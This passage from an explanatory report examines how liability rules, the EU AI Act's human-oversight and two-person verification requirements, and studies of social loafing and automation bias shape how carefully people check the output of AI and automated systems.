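| How often the AI is reliable before investment | How often after a liable developer invests | Chance of harm: expert liable / developer liable | Total benefit: expert liable / developer liable |
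|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 1.5% / 5.5% | 1.12 / 0.99 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.9% / 2.9% | 1.74 / 1.78 |
| 90% | 98% | 1.5% / 0.3% | 2.36 / 2.60 |

It's better to make the expert liable when the AI is unreliable, because checking prevents more harm than the developer's investment would, and to make the developer liable when the AI is very reliable. An expert who is liable stops checking once the AI is reliable about 89% of the time, so at 90% nobody checks or invests, and the chance of harm goes back up to 1.5%.

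At 70%, making the developer liable gives a slightly higher total benefit despite causing more harm. A more accurate AI identifies more cases where the risky option is worth taking. Checking also leads the expert to discard some advice that was right by luck.

The law could instead make the expert liable unless they checked, and the developer liable if they did. This rule encourages checking, sometimes too much. It can also fail when the AI is very good, because experts then stop checking and the developer faces no liability. A court would also need proof that the expert had really checked.

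Good checking can weaken the developer's motive to improve accuracy, because the developer can free-ride on the expert. If a liable developer expects the expert to catch 80% of hallucinations, each improvement in accuracy saves it 80% less in damages than it would without the check.

### When the user trusts the machine too much

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model what happens when a user overestimates an AI's accuracy. A policymaker decides how to divide liability between the maker and the user. The maker then chooses the AI's accuracy and price. The user decides whether to buy it, sees its prediction and chooses how much effort to put into judging the case. A fixed rule then determines whether the decision is safe or risky.

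With effort, the user can find out that the risky decision would bring no benefit even if the prediction were right, as when a patient has the disease but wouldn't benefit from treatment. Finding this out doesn't show whether the prediction is right, but it still prevents some of the harm from wrong predictions.

If the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make the user fully liable. The user then puts in the right amount of effort. The maker also chooses the right accuracy, because users will pay more for an AI that saves them from liability.

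In the other model, a fully liable expert leaves the developer with no reason to invest. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether buyers can observe accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues also find that making the user liable works perfectly if accuracy is public. Independent testing could therefore reduce the conflict between encouraging checking and encouraging investment.

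Users who are overconfident in the AI try less hard. A user's motive for effort is proportional to their share of the liability times the probability they assign to the AI being wrong. If the AI is right 98% of the time but a user believes it's right 99.5% of the time, the user has only a quarter of the motive they should have. Moving half of the liability to the maker would directly reduce that to an eighth.

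Even so, giving the maker some liability can help, because the maker's choice of accuracy depends on what users believe. If users overestimate how much each improvement helps, the maker spends too much on accuracy. A share of the liability reduces this overspending. The AI is then less accurate, which gives users more reason to make an effort. Occasionally this effect is strong enough to make users more careful overall. If users underestimate how much improvements help, the maker spends too little, and giving it more liability might not fix that. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore don't recommend one division of liability for every case.

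Neither model describes the Tempe crash very well. Both are about users who choose to buy advice and can afford to pay for the harm they cause. The driver was an employee who couldn't have paid the full cost of a death, and Uber was both her employer and the developer of the driving system.

Both models also divide a fixed amount of liability, so whatever the user pays reduces what the maker pays. But in law, prosecuting a driver doesn't have to reduce what a company owes the victim's family, and a court can make both pay enough to give them a reason to be careful. Obidzinski and Oytana mention the legal scholar Steven Shavell's proposal for automated cars, under which damages would go to the state.

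### Who answers for these cars in 2026

Who is liable for a crash mostly depends on whether the law still expects a person to watch the road. With driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, the driver has to supervise and is usually held responsible for a crash, but the maker may share the liability. In August 2025 a Miami jury considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages on top of its share of the compensation.

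Responsibility for driverless cars is moving towards companies. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Under Germany's 2021 law, a human "technical supervisor", who can work remotely, must be able to switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre. The vehicle's registered keeper is liable for injuries even if the supervisor did nothing wrong.

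Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in protecting the person in the driver's seat. While an approved car is driving itself, that person can't be prosecuted for how it drives, though they must take over when the car properly warns them to. The company behind the system is responsible for how the car drives itself. If nobody in the car is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

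The European Union is also making it easier to hold makers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims won't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they will generally still have to show that the product was defective. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Its rules on human oversight are separate from those on compensation.

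These laws are broadly consistent with the prediction by De Chiara and colleagues that liability should move to the developer as the technology improves. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to monitor the driver, but a test car like the one in Tempe still needs someone to watch the road, because its developer doesn't yet know how it will fail.

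## The EU's human oversight rule and the two-person check

Liability law determines who pays after a machine and its overseer have both failed, while the European Union's AI Act sets rules in advance. Companies and public bodies that use certain AI systems will have to put a capable person in charge of overseeing them. The Act has detailed rules on what this person must be able to do, but almost none on whether they are attentive.

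### What the overseer must be able to do

The rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. In this example, the deployer is the employer.

Article 14 mostly concerns the provider. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build in safeguards, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

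- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The EU's rule is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but knowing about automation bias may not help much. The 2010 review of complacency and bias concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

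Deployers' main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Otherwise, deployers can organise oversight as they like. An employer could comply by choosing an experienced recruiter and training them on the tool, but the Act sets no limit on how many CVs that recruiter has to review in an hour.

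### No agreed test of "effective" oversight

These duties don't apply yet, so nobody can measure how the rule affects overseers' effort. Parliament and the member states postponed the duties in July 2026. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as lifts, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

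There is also no clear standard for regulators to judge whether oversight is effective, or whether an overseer recognises automation bias, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems are high-risk but leave the duties to later guidelines, and neither set will be binding. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published its own guideline on Article 14 in December 2025, while the European standards were still unfinished.

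The most relevant of those standards is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it as the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October 2026. It has clauses on overloaded overseers, on testing for automation bias, and on keeping the people who review biometric identifications independent of each other. Testing for automation bias would be a real improvement on only making overseers aware of it. But DIN describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service. A provider might show that careful reviewers catch errors with its software, and a deployer might then give its own reviewers ten seconds per case.

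Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They list motivation, alongside the knowledge and skill that Article 14 covers, among the factors that make oversight effective.

### Does the rule make anyone check harder?

It might do so indirectly, through training and better tools. These can help overseers catch more errors per unit of effort, which makes them try harder in the human-last benchmark. With a 1% error rate and the earlier illustrative numbers, the overseer's effort is 0.1 and they catch 10% of errors. If training makes each unit of effort catch 1.5 times as many errors, effort rises to 0.15 and the overseer catches 22.5%.

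But the Act doesn't address the overseer's stake, B. If B is zero, even a well-trained overseer makes no effort. The Act's fines fall on companies and can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking Article 26. A company can avoid that fine by documenting its overseers' training and authority, even if it never learns how many errors they miss.

Overriding the machine can also have drawbacks for the overseer. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them. A recruiter who rejects the software's ranking may have to justify the delay, while one who accepts it has nothing to explain. Article 14 gives the recruiter the power to reject the ranking but does not make doing so any less awkward.

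McClune also recalls a news report that several contractors hired to grade AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They could presumably have judged the answers themselves.

### Two people for each identification

The Act has a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border control, migration and asylum authorities. This is a large exception because these authorities are some of the most likely users.

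The Act's explanatory notes, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allow both people to work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system. An automatic log of the two verifications may be enough to show that they happened.

A second checker should help because a false match gets through only if both people miss it. Suppose one person working alone catches 80% of false matches. Two people who are just as careful, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would catch 1 − 0.2², or 96%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 50%, together they would catch 1 − 0.5², or 75%, which is less than the 80% one person catches alone.

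The benchmark shows why people might reduce their effort this much. When someone else is also checking, your effort matters only in the cases they miss. If each person bears the whole loss from an error, each one's effort e satisfies e = a(1 − e), where a is the effort they would make alone, so e = a/(1 + a). The table uses the earlier numbers (a loss of 100 per error and an effort cost of 5 for full care) and assumes 8% of the machine's matches are false.

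| Arrangement | Effort per person | False matches caught | Total of losses and effort per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 0.80 | 80% | 4.80 |
| Two, each as careful as one alone | 0.80 | 96% | 6.72 |
| Two, each bearing the whole loss | 0.44 | 69% | 4.44 |
| Two, each bearing half the loss | 0.29 | 49% | 4.90 |

In the third row, the two checkers miss more than one person would, but the total falls because two half-careful checks take less effort than one careful check. This is efficient slackening if 100 is the whole loss, but for false matches it probably isn't. If a wrongful detention does 1,000 of harm and the checkers still feel only 100 of it, adding the second person raises the total from about 19 to about 27.

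In this model, suppose two people check each decision and each bears the full loss that a lone checker would. Adding the second checker then lowers the share of errors caught only if the first would have caught more than about 62% alone. A careless overseer is already making little effort and can't reduce it much further, so a second person would still help in a job like approving a coding agent's commands.

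The calculation also assumes that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful for face matching. The software picks the most similar person from a large database, so its false matches tend to be lookalikes that would fool both checkers. Two checkers also reject more correct matches than one. If each wrongly rejects 10% and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject 19%.

### Monitoring a machine in pairs

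Psychologists call free-riding in a group *social loafing*. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have studied it in people who monitor automation. In their experiments, participants check an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other jobs.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, randomly assigned 36 people, nearly all students, to check an automated system's decisions alone or with a partner. The system made 144 decisions in about 48 minutes, and participants could verify each one by clicking to reveal two pieces of raw data. Partners sat on either side of a dividing wall and couldn't talk. They knew the experimenters would evaluate only the team's performance, and that a decision counted as checked if either partner had checked it.

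| | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 |
| Each member of a pair | 85 |
| Pair combined | 125 |

Each member of a pair checked 25% less than someone working alone (p = 0.03). The gap grew during the session because people working alone checked slightly more over time, while people in pairs checked slightly less.

The paper concludes that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. The data don't fully support this, because the pairs checked 13 more decisions than people working alone. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.18), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 fewer to 31 more. If two people had each checked as many decisions as a solo worker, choosing independently, they would have covered about 137, or 25 more than one person. The best guess is that loafing wasted about half of that gain, though the result is consistent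 with losing all or none of it.

The automation never failed in this experiment, so it measured how much people checked, not whether they caught errors. Other experiments included failures. In one with 46 participants, those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*).

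In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people in pairs found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the partners' combined performance was no better than one person's. The experiments also tested feedback on individual performance as a remedy. Pairs who expected this feedback after the session checked about as much as people working alone, and they did better as a team.

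This is some of the clearest evidence that people can check less carefully because they are less motivated. Expecting feedback doesn't improve anyone's eyesight or memory, so the other pairs could have found more failures than they did. They may not have been wrong to ease off, though, because two other tasks competed for their attention, and Cymek and colleagues don't report whether people in pairs did those tasks better.

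It also suggests that separate verification, as the AI Act requires, isn't enough to prevent loafing. The partners in the 2016 experiment already worked separately. Loafing fell in the later experiments because each person expected someone to look at their individual results. A log of two clicks would create that expectation only if somebody later compared each click with the right answer.

### Inspecting after a robot

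A partner can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to search pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. Half of them worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm appeared to have inspected first, with red marks on the defects it had supposedly found. The robot's inspection was staged. The analysis covers 42 people, who each saw 320 pictures.

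The pictures were blurred, and participants used the mouse to move a small window that showed one patch clearly. This let the researchers record how much of each board people looked at and for how long. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet they seemed to try just as hard. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board and spent about the same time on it, from 19 seconds at the start to 11 by the end. Both also said they had put in a lot of effort.

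The researchers suggest that people who worked after the robot still moved the mouse but took in less of what they saw. If so, a camera or a timer wouldn't reveal the problem. An employer would have to test whether people catch errors.

However, the difference in detection is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. This choice is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction in advance, but the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06 or 0.07.

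The rare-target effect could also explain the result without any loafing. People working alone had 96 defects to find, while people working after the robot had only five that weren't already marked, and none in the first 240 pictures. Like airport screeners, they may have become reluctant to report a faint scratch because unmarked defects were so rare. The researchers could separate the explanations by giving people working alone boards with equally few defects.

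People and the robot together still found more defects than people working alone. People working alone found about 80% of defects, or 19 of every 24. In the last 80 pictures, the robot marked 19 defects and people added 3.3, for a total of about 22, assuming that people left the correct marks in place. If they had searched as well as people working alone, the total would have been about 23.

Other studies suggest that the effect of a partner depends on the task. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch describe one in which the second of two human inspectors checked less over time after seeing that the first made hardly any mistakes. In another, people filled as many gift bags when working with a robot or a human partner as they did alone. Filling a bag is easier to see and count than noticing a scratch.

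### Green's and Laux's proposals

Ben Green thinks that laws like this one can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so an oversight rule makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can tell critics that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person may take the blame, as the safety driver did in Tempe. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control.

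Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and could reject it. Under this rule, a city that wanted to use face recognition would first have to test its checkers on known false matches. If two checkers caught no more false matches than one did, the city couldn't cite the second checker as a safeguard.

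Green's case is strongest where an agency relies on the overseer to make a bad system safe, and weaker where the machine is already better than the people it assists. Imperfect inspectors and an imperfect robot together found more defects than inspectors alone, and a demanding approval process could delay such a system for years. Some of the evidence is also more encouraging than Green's conclusion, since the prospect of individual feedback was enough to remove loafing in Cymek's experiments. Green was also writing about governments, whereas the AI Act also covers private companies.

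In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux observes that the AI Act addresses overseers' competence but gives little guidance on making them effective, and that they may also have bad incentives. Democracies don't assume that officials are honest and diligent, so they limit terms of office, demand reasons for decisions and let courts review them. Laux wants similar arrangements for the people who oversee AI, including limited mandates, collective decisions and accountability to others.

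For the city's face-recognition checkers, this could mean rotating the job, writing down a reason for each confirmation and having an auditor test them. If 1% of matches are false, the auditor would need 10,000 ordinary matches to see how a checker handles 100 false ones. Planting 100 known false matches would let the auditor estimate the checker's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points.

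Collective decisions are the riskiest part of Laux's proposal, because they encourage the loafing that Cymek found in pairs. Each person would also need to be scored individually. Auditors can slacken too, particularly if they rarely find anything, but they have fewer cases to examine and can use planted errors to report a definite number.

Article 26 lets deployers organise their own oversight, so a company could introduce all of these checks without a change in the law. But a company that trained its reviewers and never tested them would probably also comply.
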